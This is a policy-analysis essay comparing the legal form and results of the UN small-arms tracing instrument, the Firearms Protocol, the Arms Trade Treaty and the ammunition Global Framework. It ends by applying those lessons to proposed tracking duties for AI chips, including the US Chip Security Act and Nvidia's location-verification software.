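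Several countries told the meeting that the instrument's political form was an obstacle, and that a binding text would make it easier to get their own ministries to work together. Their testimony carries some weight because they were describing their own governments, though some of them had probably wanted a treaty all along. But the meeting also heard evidence that contact points with good lines of communication at home and abroad could exchange critical information within days under the same political text, even in the most complex cases.

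UN members have never agreed to let anyone turn such accounts into a systematic record. The 2011 delegates gave little information on the outcome of particular traces, and the Survey did not try to measure progress from what they said. Several delegates complained that too few states were filing the reports that the instrument requires. *Gaining Perspective* (McDonald 2017) reports that whether to analyse implementation using national reports was one of the disputes that held up the final text at the biennial meeting of June 2016. Some states also still opposed any mention by name of the International Small Arms Control Standards, a set of voluntary UN guidelines. A government that objects to naming voluntary guidelines is unlikely to be worried only about legal obligation. It seems more concerned about outsiders judging its performance, which Abbott and Snidal would count as delegation.

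### Why traces fail

UNIDIR's *The International Tracing Instrument* (2018) gives the most detailed account of the obstacles. It covers a one-day meeting of experts in Geneva in February 2018. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, does not name the experts or count how many held each view. It ran the project with Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones and so has an interest in getting answers about them.

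The experts commonly saw tracing requests go unanswered, and they named lack of capacity as one of several causes. A reply about a single weapon could take months. One country's procedure required officials to bring every illicit weapon to the capital, which it could not afford. In another, officers photographed a foreign gun and then did not know whom to contact, at home or abroad.

Secrecy was another obstacle. Traces often reveal sensitive deliveries or weapons that a government has lost, and the experts said this discouraged states from answering trace requests even where their record systems were good. The instrument's exceptions give such governments ample grounds to refuse, and a treaty drafted in 2005 would almost certainly have included the same exceptions.

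The experts also blamed the lack of a legal basis, the problem most directly related to the instrument's form. Many states have no law on tracing, so others could challenge in court their officials' attempts to trace weapons. Police therefore often relied on binding agreements, such as the Firearms Protocol, regional conventions or bilateral deals, when they asked for help abroad. Without one, cooperation depended on political will, and the results were often poor.

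This is the best evidence that supporters of a treaty were right. A treaty gives a cautious official something to cite, and the experts found this mattered in practice. But they added that investigators ran into trouble even under a treaty if their country had not written it into national law. A government that passes a tracing law gives its police a legal basis whether or not a treaty requires it to. The supporters' argument therefore depends on whether treaties lead governments to pass tracing laws they would not otherwise have passed, which the experts did not address.

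UNIDIR also compared the outcomes of five UN meetings between 2008 and 2016. All five called for more help with marking and record-keeping, and four asked states to set up contact points and to report. The repetition suggests that these requests were not having much effect. Only one of the five meetings recommended national measures on import marking.

### The Firearms Protocol and import marks

Import marking is the best available test of whether legal form changed what states did, because the Firearms Protocol makes it a binding duty while the tracing instrument makes it only a qualified political commitment.

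UNIDIR's experts said that most states did not mark imports. Their report cites a 2012 study of national reports by Parker and Green, which found that fewer than 10 per cent of reporting states said they made sure that imported weapons carried a mark identifying the importing country. UNIDIR gives no percentage for marking at manufacture, but notes that many, but not all, states require it by law.

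Even if every UN member had reported, that figure of fewer than 10 per cent would mean at most 19 states. The Protocol had at least 40 parties from the day it took effect in 2005, so at least half of the governments with a legal duty to mark imports were not telling the UN that they did. Some may have marked imports without mentioning it, and others may not have reported at all. Still, it seems unlikely that the legal duty was working well either.

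The Protocol had 114 parties by 2018. The United States and Russia, two of the largest arms producers, have never joined, and China signed in 2002 but ratified only in 2023. Their absence matters less for import marks than for tracing, because importing states are responsible for import marks. Many importing states are parties, and most of those apparently still do not mark the weapons they import.

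Regional treaties have done somewhat better, at least in places. The experts gave examples of weapons with special marks used by members of the West African convention on small arms or the Nairobi Protocol, which covers the Great Lakes region and the Horn of Africa. The marks greatly shortened the search by pointing investigators to a region, especially for weapons made decades earlier. Uganda, which belongs to the Nairobi Protocol, set out to mark every small arm in its military and police stores. A photograph in the Small Arms Survey's 2012 yearbook shows Ugandan police marks on a Chinese rifle.

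Legal force may not explain this success. Regional organisations also gave their members marking machines, training and model laws, so countries that marked their guns had usually received help as well as a legal duty. The Firearms Protocol is equally binding, but states do not receive marking machines for joining it.

UNIDIR's experts proposed several remedies for the lack of import marks, most of which require no new law. An exporting country could make the mark a condition of sale, much as exporters already demand promises not to resell weapons. A factory could apply the buyer's mark before shipping, or a country that resells old weapons could mark them for a buyer that lacks the equipment. All of these use the seller's leverage over the buyer. Exporters could adopt them now, but they would bear some cost and might lose sales to less demanding competitors.

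### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty shows what can happen when supporters of a binding text refuse to give way. It sets rules for exports of conventional weapons, including small arms. The United States agreed in 2009 to negotiate it on condition that the conference decide by consensus. Two conferences failed to agree, the second in March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Its supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by a large majority, with only those three countries voting against. A few delegates had suggested something similar for tracing on the last morning of the 2005 talks.

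This success is evidence against the fear that the tracing instrument would set a precedent for weaker agreements. Governments that had settled for a political text in 2005 obtained a treaty on arms transfers eight years later. To get it, they had to abandon consensus, a step France had called a much more dangerous precedent.

The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014, less than 21 months after its adoption. The Firearms Protocol took more than four years. Ratification does take time, as opponents of a tracing treaty argued, but the delay varies and can be short when enough governments want the treaty.

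The opponents' argument about coverage has held up better. The Arms Trade Treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it, according to Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigned for it. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it in 2013, but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to ratify. Russia, India and Iran have never signed, as ABC Color's *La opacidad en la compraventa de armas aumenta* (2026) reports. China joined in 2020. The tracing instrument covers all of these countries, but it is only politically binding.

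The parties' reporting record is mediocre for a legal duty with a fixed deadline:

| Measure | Share of parties or reports |
|---|---|
| Parties that reported fully in 2025 on their 2024 trade | 40 per cent (46 parties), down from 44 per cent a year earlier |
| Parties that had filed a 2024 report ten months after the deadline | 68 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for 2022 |
| Parties that had filed every report due | 63 per cent |
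| Parties whose reports were detailed enough to count as significantly transparent | 23 per cent (26 parties) |
| Reports that governments withheld from the public | 31 per cent |

The 40 and 23 per cent figures come from the treaty's independent monitor, as ABC Color reported them, and the others come from Control Arms. Lateness probably explains most of the gap between 40 and 68 per cent. The monitor listed China, Brazil and Germany among the parties that had not reported fully. Control Arms counts only 53 parties that regulate parts and components, although the treaty requires all parties to do so. At the parties' conference in August 2026, the EU said that reporting remained low and called for technical help and political outreach, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures*.

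Nonetheless, the treaty's parties produce information that members of the tracing instrument do not. Their reports for 2024 declared trade in about 2.5 million small arms and light weapons. The parties meet every year, and a secretariat collects their reports. Reporting rates are public, and an independent monitor can check who reported and name those who did not. The treaty therefore rates higher than the instrument on delegation as well as on obligation, and the extra information may result more from the secretariat and the monitor than from the treaty's binding obligations.

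### What the comparison can prove

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of legal form, mainly because governments chose which treaties to join. A government that ratified the Firearms Protocol may already have wanted to mark imported guns, in which case parties would tend to mark more than other states even if ratification changed nothing. This bias should make treaties look more effective than they are, which makes the low rate of import marking more striking.

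But a poor country may also ratify a treaty to win aid or please its neighbours, and then be unable to carry it out. Many of the states that most wanted binding rules in 2005 were importers with limited police budgets. Low compliance among them reflects a lack of money and staff more than the instrument's legal form, though richer importers might have responded differently to a legal duty. UNIDIR's experts thought that inadequate technical, logistical or financial capacity was a key reason for failed traces, and changing the legal form would not provide a country with record-keeping software.

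Which treaties a state joins also has little to do with its attitude to law. In eastern Africa, 15 states belong to the regional centre that carries out the Nairobi Protocol, but only two of them have joined the Arms Trade Treaty. Most of these governments accepted binding duties on their own small arms but stayed out of binding rules on arms transfers. Using Arms Trade Treaty membership to separate governments that accept legal duties from those that avoid them would therefore misclassify most of this group.

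The agreements also call for different amounts of work. A report on last year's exports takes a few officials some weeks, while marking imported guns means handling each one. If parties to the Arms Trade Treaty report more often than states mark imports, the difference in effort may be enough to explain why.

A better test would follow the same countries before and after they ratified a treaty and compare them with similar countries that did not. It would also examine weapons instead of relying on government reports. Investigators who recover guns in conflict zones can see which ones carry import marks and from which countries. They could check whether a country's guns were more likely to carry the mark after it ratified. Testing whether police answer tracing requests would separately require collecting both the requests and the replies.

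The UN has come closest to measuring the tracing instrument's effect with a Sustainable Development Goals indicator, the share of seized, found or surrendered weapons whose illicit origin the authorities have traced. UNIDIR's experts wanted a clearer method for collecting the data, and several doubted that a higher share would mean less trafficking. Even so, the indicator would measure what the instrument is supposed to achieve.

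On the evidence so far, opponents of a treaty were right that a political instrument would cover more states, though this was nearly true by definition. It also took effect sooner, but only formally, since many governments were not ready when it applied to them and some had no contact point more than five years later. Supporters of a treaty were right that some officials take a binding text more seriously and that police sometimes need one. They were probably wrong that a treaty would have led most states to mark imports, because the Protocol has not done so.

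### Attempts to change the legal form

Supporters have continued to call for a binding tracing instrument, but negotiations on one have not begun. At the biennial meeting in July 2008, the Caribbean Community argued that the text should have been binding. The organisation that runs the Nairobi Protocol asked the meeting to recommend starting a process to make it binding, but the meeting made no such recommendation. Acheson and Spies (2008) report in *Conference Highlights* that, at Colombia's request, delegates added a paragraph noting that some states emphasised the importance of a legally binding instrument. The United States then asked for a balancing sentence, which recorded the view of others that negotiation had already settled the question. Delegates raised the idea again in 2010 and 2011, without result.

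Governments that wanted binding rules have had more success with the Arms Trade Treaty and with two regional conventions, for West Africa in 2006 and Central Africa in 2010. In 2018, UNIDIR's experts similarly suggested bringing more countries into the existing treaties that cover tracing, and helping governments write the instrument's commitments into national law. Either step would give police a legal basis for tracing without renegotiation of the 2005 instrument.

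UN members have spent more effort on keeping the instrument technically up to date, which opponents of a treaty had said would be easier with a political text. But progress was slow after experts recommended a technical committee on marking in 2011. A second expert meeting discussed weapons with polymer frames or interchangeable parts in 2015, and in 2022 Belgium submitted a paper calling for a technical expert group, according to a document list from UNODA. States created the group at their review conference in June 2024, according to UNIDIR's *Supporting substantive preparations for the Programme of Action*. The 13 years between the recommendation and the group's creation were longer than the Arms Trade Treaty took from the start of its negotiations to its entry into force.

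The group first met in New York on 4 and 5 June 2026, during the ninth biennial meeting, with Sierra Leone's ambassador in the chair (United Nations 2026). Its mandate covers polymer frames, modular weapons, 3D-printed guns and technology to prevent diversion, according to a UNIDIR briefing for delegates. The mandate does not include legal form. The group can only make recommendations, and IANSA notes that it must do so by consensus. It will not meet again until 2028.

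About 140 states attended the biennial meeting, according to Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States*, written by a volunteer who observed it for the Catholic peace movement. He describes a mostly constructive week that ended badly. The United States and Iran objected to what both called gendered language in the final document. Iran also disliked passages on maritime security, and the United States dissociated itself from several paragraphs, including one on natural resources. No revised text was available when he wrote. None of the objections he describes concerned marking, records or tracing, but because the states were again seeking consensus, two governments could delay a document that covered all three.

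## What became of ammunition after 2005

When the working group left ammunition out of the tracing instrument, it recommended that the UN deal with the subject separately. The General Assembly adopted the Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management on 4 December 2023, almost eighteen years after it adopted the tracing instrument. The framework is a set of political commitments on ammunition of every calibre, from manufacture until it is fired or destroyed.

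| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2005 | The First Committee adopts a French and German resolution on surplus ammunition |
| 2006–2008 | A first group of government experts studies surplus stocks |
| December 2017 | The General Assembly calls for consultations and a second expert group |
| September 2021 | The second group's report appears |
| December 2021 | The Assembly orders negotiations |
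| May 2022 – June 2023 | A new open-ended working group negotiates the Framework in four sessions |
| 4 December 2023 | The Assembly adopts the Framework |
| June 2025 | States hold a preparatory meeting |
| 2027 | First full review meeting due |

### A start with surplus stocks

France and Germany took the first step five days after the First Committee voted on the tracing instrument. *UN First Committee Update* (Johnson 2005) reports that the committee adopted their resolution without a vote, after many revisions and after a last problem with the United States was settled. The resolution invited interested states to check, voluntarily, whether they held more ammunition than they needed, and called proper controls indispensable for preventing explosions, pollution or diversion. Some governments that joined the consensus pointed out that the resolution created no new obligations.

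This was narrower than what the working group had requested, which was for the UN to address ammunition comprehensively. The resolution's main paragraph contains nothing on marks or records. Old shells in a badly run depot can explode and kill people living nearby, and a government could want to prevent that whatever it thought about tracing. The first expert group, which reported in 2008, kept to the same subject. Its work led to the International Ammunition Technical Guidelines, a voluntary UN manual on storing and handling ammunition. The Assembly did not call for another expert group for nine years.

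### Ammunition at the small arms meetings

Governments that wanted ammunition in the small arms agreements tried to bring it in at the regular meetings on the Programme of Action. McDonald, who advised the chairman of the June 2016 meeting, Courtenay Rattray of Jamaica, lists ammunition first among eight sticking points on the day before the meeting closed. A push for agreement the next morning failed partly because some states objected even to implicit references to ammunition and to the Arms Trade Treaty. Rattray then brought the opposing sides together, and that afternoon the meeting adopted a seventh draft by consensus. One paragraph was an attempt, in McDonald's words, to "paper over" the disagreement on whether the programme applied to ammunition, parts and explosives. Iran let the text pass but dissociated itself from that paragraph.

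The Arms Trade Treaty was contentious because it had already brought ammunition into binding law. According to Control Arms' *Background* (2025), parties must apply the treaty's prohibitions and export risk assessments to ammunition, but its article on preventing diversion does not cover ammunition. McDonald had feared in 2005 that later negotiators would treat guns and ammunition separately, and the treaty's negotiators did so for what happens after a shipment leaves, though not for export decisions.

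The same dispute arose at the 2018 review conference and kept diplomats from going home, according to Bjertén (2025), in *The First Meeting of a New Global Framework on Ammunition*. She writes for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a campaign group that wanted ammunition included. She reports that most states also wanted it included and that a small number blocked this for years, but she does not name them or give vote counts.

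Bjertén thinks frustration with this minority drove the supporters to other forums. That may explain why the Assembly ordered negotiations in 2021, but the 2018 conference cannot have prompted the second round of expert work, because the Assembly had called for it six months earlier. The experts recognised in their report that no international agreement dealt specifically with the poor management of ammunition.

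### A political text from the outset

In its mandate of December 2021, the Assembly settled the legal form before negotiations began by asking for "a set of political commitments". No delegation could then spend the talks arguing for a treaty, as many had in 2004 and 2005. The Assembly also protected national laws on owning, possessing and using ammunition. That would have addressed one concern American officials probably had in 2005, that the UN would interfere with privately owned guns and cartridges.

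The 2005 warnings about a bad precedent fit these talks better than they fit the Arms Trade Treaty. The talks were the closest successor to the tracing negotiations, and governments gave up on a treaty before the talks began. No source shows that anyone cited the tracing instrument as the reason.

The new group's final report, the UN General Assembly's *Open-ended working group to elaborate a set of political commitments* (2023), records 38 meetings under a German chairman, Albrecht von Wittke. The Assembly had planned three sessions and added a fourth. Campaigners had more access than in 2004, when the earlier working group shut them out after four days. The UN broadcast the open formal sessions online, and each session included a meeting for outside organisations.

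The group adopted its report without a vote on 9 June 2023, with Russia and Belarus dissociating themselves. Maletta and Mustafić, in *The Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management*, report that Russia objected to language on gender and to the lack of a "categorical prohibition" on supplying ammunition to anyone not authorised by the recipient country's government. They add that the two countries had reportedly not raised their concerns earlier in the talks. Iran wanted both the preamble and the main part of the text to stress that the commitments were voluntary, which EU members thought unnecessary. The guiding principles in the adopted text state that the commitments are voluntary.

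The First Committee voted on the resolution in November 2023. Some states still did not want it to mention discussions of ammunition under the Arms Trade Treaty and the Programme of Action, and the committee voted on that passage separately and kept it. No state voted against the resolution as a whole in the committee or the Assembly, and the same five abstained both times: Belarus, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Saudi Arabia said that each country should decide on its own ammunition controls. The United States, whose "red line" had helped keep ammunition out of the tracing instrument, did not abstain.

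### What states promised on marks, records and tracing

The Framework has 15 objectives and 85 measures, most of them on subjects such as storage, safety, export checks and aid. Marking and tracing share one objective, and two others deal with information on ammunition that has gone astray. The commitments are much weaker than those for guns:

| | Tracing instrument (weapons) | Global Framework (ammunition) |
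|---|---|---|
| Marks at manufacture | States undertake to require a unique mark on every weapon | States "consider" minimum marks, such as maker and year, and lot or batch numbers |
| Marks for the buyer | Import mark "to the extent possible" | A state buying ammunition without basic marks should ask the factory for the maker, calibre or type, and lot number |
| Records | At least 30 years for manufacture and 20 for the rest | Adequate inventories of state stocks and "relevant records" of transfers, with no minimum period |
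| Helping other states | Answer tracing requests promptly, with listed grounds for refusal | Share information that supports tracing "where jointly agreed" |
| Reporting | Every two years | Voluntary, every two years from 2028 |

The Framework covers all calibres, but its objectives on marking and on inventories concern only ammunition "under national ownership and control", meaning mainly military and police stocks. Neither objective covers cartridges on sale in a gun shop. Five of the seven measures on marking also apply only where they are "economically viable", which leaves governments wide discretion over whether to apply them.

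States also agreed to take "reasonable measures" to identify the origin of ammunition they seize, where national law allows and where this is feasible. They are to look for either the maker or the last lawful user, and to check any marks against existing records. This is much the same as tracing a gun. But if police in one country seize cartridges made in another, the Framework commits the maker's government to help only where the two countries have agreed to cooperate, a condition the tracing instrument does not contain.

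### How much a lot number can show

Since 2005, the technical case for marking ammunition by lot has become clearer, and so has its main weakness, which is that a lot number may not identify the buyer. According to the Framework's annex, a lot may contain thousands to millions of rounds, and a factory may use one lot to fill orders from several countries. Suppose a factory sells a lot of a million cartridges in equal parts to four armies, and police later seize a crate from it. They can use the lot number to trace the crate to the factory, but the factory's records will show four possible sources.

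The annex's remedy is for the factory to add a sublot number for each buyer during production. The police could then go straight to one army. A buyer can also ask the factory not to split a lot between customers. The sublot number helps only if the buyer records it, so the Framework suggests that states enter it in their inventories. Neither the annex nor the measures estimate what any of this would cost. The annex says only that techniques such as laser marking, microtags and chemical tagging "may offer cost-effective solutions" for marking single rounds.

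Brazil requires lot and buyer marks on cartridges for its police and armed forces. After gunmen killed the Rio de Janeiro councillor Marielle Franco in March 2018, investigators found cartridge cases from a lot that the maker had sold to the Federal Police in 2006. Brazilian newspapers reported that the lot ran to well over a million rounds, and that cases from it had also turned up after a massacre in São Paulo state in 2015. The marks identified the original buyer within days, but the lot was too large for them to show which office had lost the ammunition, or when. Smaller lots or sublots would have narrowed the search.

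Some governments have accepted treaty duties to mark ammunition. The West African small arms convention of 2006 calls for cartridges to carry a lot number, the maker, the country and year of manufacture, and the buyer's identity if the factory knows it. Most of its members import their ammunition, so the rule depends on foreign factories agreeing to apply the marks. A large army can insist on the marks when it orders ammunition, but a small police force may find this harder.

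Much of the ammunition that police recover carries less than this. In a statement to the ammunition talks in June 2023, the Small Arms Survey (2023) reported that only about 11 per cent of the crime ammunition in its Caribbean sample, and 28 per cent in a sample from four European countries, bore a year of production. It supported the Caribbean Community's security agency, which wanted year marks in the Framework, and the adopted text mentions them. The Survey also recommended marking the country of production, because large producers have factories in several countries. The Framework's list of example marks omits the country, although the West African governments had thought it worth including in 2006.

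The most poorly marked cartridges in these figures may well be ones that the Framework's marking objective does not cover, because commercial makers often leave off the year. This is an inference, since the Survey's statement does not separate military from commercial ammunition. The Survey also pointed out that national ballistics laboratories already hold large collections of data and images on illicit ammunition, which investigators could use without building a new system. These data can show which types and makes are circulating, but a cartridge without a lot or buyer mark still can't be traced to a particular buyer.

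When delegates discussed whether marking individual cartridge cases was feasible, the Sporting Shooters' Association of Australia opposed it. The association objected that marking would add cumbersome steps to production and affect shooters who refill and reuse empty cases. It has an interest in avoiding regulation, but reloading is a real complication. A number on a reused case would identify whoever bought the original cartridge, who may have had nothing to do with the last shot. Reloading is a weaker objection to marking military ammunition, which is the Framework's main concern.

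### The first meetings

States held their first meeting under the Framework in New York from 23 to 27 June 2025. IANSA's *Preparatory Meeting of States* names the chairman as Marthinus van Schalkwyk of South Africa, which had brokered the ammunition question in June 2005. The agenda was mostly procedural. Control Arms reports that delegates recommended a review meeting every six years, starting in 2027, endorsed a template for voluntary reports, and invited governments to submit a first overview of their progress in 2026. They also proposed two five-day meetings of technical experts after 2027, with marking and tracing technologies among the possible subjects. Bjertén reports that Russia again dissociated itself from the outcome.

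Ammunition marking still needed promoting. In its statement to the meeting, the Small Arms Survey listed ammunition marking, record-keeping, profiling and tracing among the topics it wanted this and later meetings to take up.

Ammunition may meanwhile have become less contentious at the small arms meetings. A dispute over it dominated the end of the 2018 conference, but two accounts of the quarrels at the end of the June 2026 meeting do not mention it. One is by Pax Christi International. The other, Shooting News Weekly's *‘We Have Lawyers’*, is a hostile account written from the point of view of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. It reports that the United States asked for votes on several paragraphs, the chairman relied on UN lawyers to avoid them, and the meeting adopted its document over the American objection. The two accounts are not a full record, but they disagree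 about almost everything else. Supporters of ammunition controls now have a forum of their own, which probably eased the dispute somewhat.

### Whether the subject was deferred or lost

Governments that gave way in June 2005 can fairly say that they only postponed dealing with ammunition in general. The UN did hold a separate process, which covered dangers that adding cartridges to the tracing instrument would not have reduced, such as accidental explosions at ammunition sites. More than 100 countries have had such explosions in the past four decades, according to Bjertén. UNIDIR calls the Framework the first international instrument dedicated to conventional ammunition.

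The argument is much weaker for tracing, the subject of the 2005 talks. It took sixteen years for anyone to receive a mandate to negotiate on marking ammunition, and the resulting Framework lacks the tracing instrument's central promise, that governments will answer each other's tracing requests. States did agree to look into the origin of the ammunition they seize, but cross-border help still depends on goodwill or on older treaties, such as the Firearms Protocol.

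Supporters of including ammunition probably lost fewer commitments through the delay than they might claim, because the most they could realistically have won in June 2005 was something like the Protocol's weak clause on helping to trace ammunition.

The greater loss was in preparation for the ammunition talks. In 2006 the Assembly asked about surplus stocks. If it had instead asked a group to study the tracing of cartridges, as the experts of 2002 and 2003 had done for guns, delegates would have had advice on lot sizes, split lots and buyer marks years before the talks began. On the present timetable, the technical experts will not discuss ammunition marking under the Framework until after the 2027 meeting, and then only if states choose that subject.

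## How far governments would accept obligations on each AI chip

For tracking purposes, AI chips resemble rifles more than cartridges. Each one costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, works for several years and can have its own serial number. The quantities are also manageable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale to Chinese buyers of nearly 880,000 chips from the American designers Nvidia and AMD, though none had shipped. The approved total is smaller than the number of military small arms and light weapons the world produces each year.

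No international agreement yet sets obligations for individual AI chips. The evidence on what governments would accept comes from national laws, company policies and researchers' proposals.

### Six possible duties

| Duty | What it would mean for an AI chip | Nearest equivalent for guns |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The maker gives each chip a unique identity | Factory mark |
| Sale record | Each seller records who bought which chip | Manufacturing and transfer records |
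| Import record | The importing country records the chip's arrival and its holder | Import mark |
| Reported location | The chip or its owner regularly reports where it is | None |
| Answers to foreign queries | A government tells another who bought a chip that has turned up in the wrong place | Tracing request |
| International registry | A body outside any one government keeps the list | The clearing house that delegates rejected |

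Reported location has no equivalent for guns because a rifle cannot send signals that reveal where it is, as an AI chip in a data centre can. In the most widely discussed method, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. Servers in several places can narrow the area further. The chip has to sign its reply with a key stored inside it, or another machine could answer in its place. The check therefore works only if the factory has given each chip its own identity.

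The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell California from Shenzhen, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait. American officials worry about chips being diverted through both countries.

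### Two predictions

One prediction is that governments would treat AI chips as they treated guns. They would accept serial numbers, which cost makers little, and records kept nationally. They would refuse to give foreign officials or a central body access to those records, and they would choose a political agreement over a treaty. Worries about cost and secrecy led to that result for guns, and governments would probably have the same worries about hardware that runs their intelligence services' AI systems.

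The opposite prediction is that chips would get stricter duties than guns. Many companies make guns, but a handful design nearly all advanced AI chips and even fewer manufacture them, so a rule that binds a few firms would cover most of the supply. A check that costs a few dollars is also a smaller share of the price of a chip worth tens of thousands than of a cheap pistol. The United States was the firmest opponent of a binding tracing instrument in 2005, but its Congress now wants to track the chips the country exports.

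No published source makes either prediction from the tracing talks. The first is based on how governments behaved twenty years ago when the product was small arms rather than chips. The second is based mostly on what one government wants from its customers.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. In its original text, printed as the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Commerce Department had 180 days to require every covered chip to have "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, sets out the main differences between the two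 versions, while admitting to having no legal experience:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Location verification | One of several, including on-site audits and location signals, as the Commerce Department chooses |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | "Shall" | "May", within two years of the study |
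| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |

If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about the end of 2030. The March text also asks for verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", which resembles the phrase "to the extent possible" that delegates used in 2005 to weaken import marking. ZDNet Korea adds that companies can count some of their existing security practices as a mechanism, and that the Commerce Secretary may waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible because the industry's trade association opposed the bill that month.

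Even so, the bill goes further than the tracing instrument's commitments for importers. Commerce would have to make some mechanism a legal requirement for every covered chip that leaves the country. Rehman also complains that the on-site audits are "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice.

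The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. Firms that make or sell the chips without needing a licence would have to answer the department's questions, and the office expected them to have the information already. This makes cost a weaker objection than it was for countries that would have had to buy machines to stamp guns. But the estimate leaves out most of what exporters would pay, because the office does not count conditions on an export licence as a mandate.

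By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

### The export rules behind the bill

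The United States wants to know where its chips are because it restricts who may have them. Exporters need a licence for the most advanced chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China. Another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of the next generation, Blackwell, to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland.

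The American government has been divided on this. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an early version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). He endorsed the complaint that it would limit the president's freedom in dealing with China. The claim that the United States wants to track its chips therefore applies best to Congress.

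The Chip Security Act gained support in Congress after a scandal in the autumn of 2026, according to Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, quoted in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The scandal concerned a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Megaspeed is under American criminal investigation for allegedly smuggling some of them to China, and says it complies with export law. The rapid growth in support is a poor guide to what Congress would have accepted without the scandal, although a law passed in response could long outlast it.

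The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November 2026 also addresses a problem that the gun trade does not have. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. The rule restricts this kind of remote access and, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion. A week later the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them.

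Remote access limits what any of the six duties could achieve. A chip may have a serial number, a complete sales history and a verified location in Kuala Lumpur while a customer who could not lawfully buy it uses it remotely. To detect this, a government would need to know who is using the chip, and data centres regard their customer lists as confidential. An agreement that copied the tracing instrument would not cover remote use, because in 2005 delegates considered only who had owned a weapon.

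### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia first argued publicly against built-in controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that a switch for disabling chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in access for officials, in which researchers found serious flaws. But he did not object to optional software that the user controls.

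The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the security argument to location checks, which it expects to expose the systems that use the chips, including those of American allies. The bill's supporters answer that it involves no kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's reply to critics, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the sentence it quotes as proof only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It does not stop a maker from adding one.

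The industry also argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately accepted that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral source, but Nvidia's next step supports his account.

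On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang answered questions from House committees, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies where each chip is and whether it is genuine, so that export officials can audit it, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). The next day Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. In October the company was still calling the known diversion insignificant.

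The technical design of Nvidia's software stays within what Reber found acceptable in 2025, but some customers can no longer decline it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which reads data from the chips without changing anything and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also check cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

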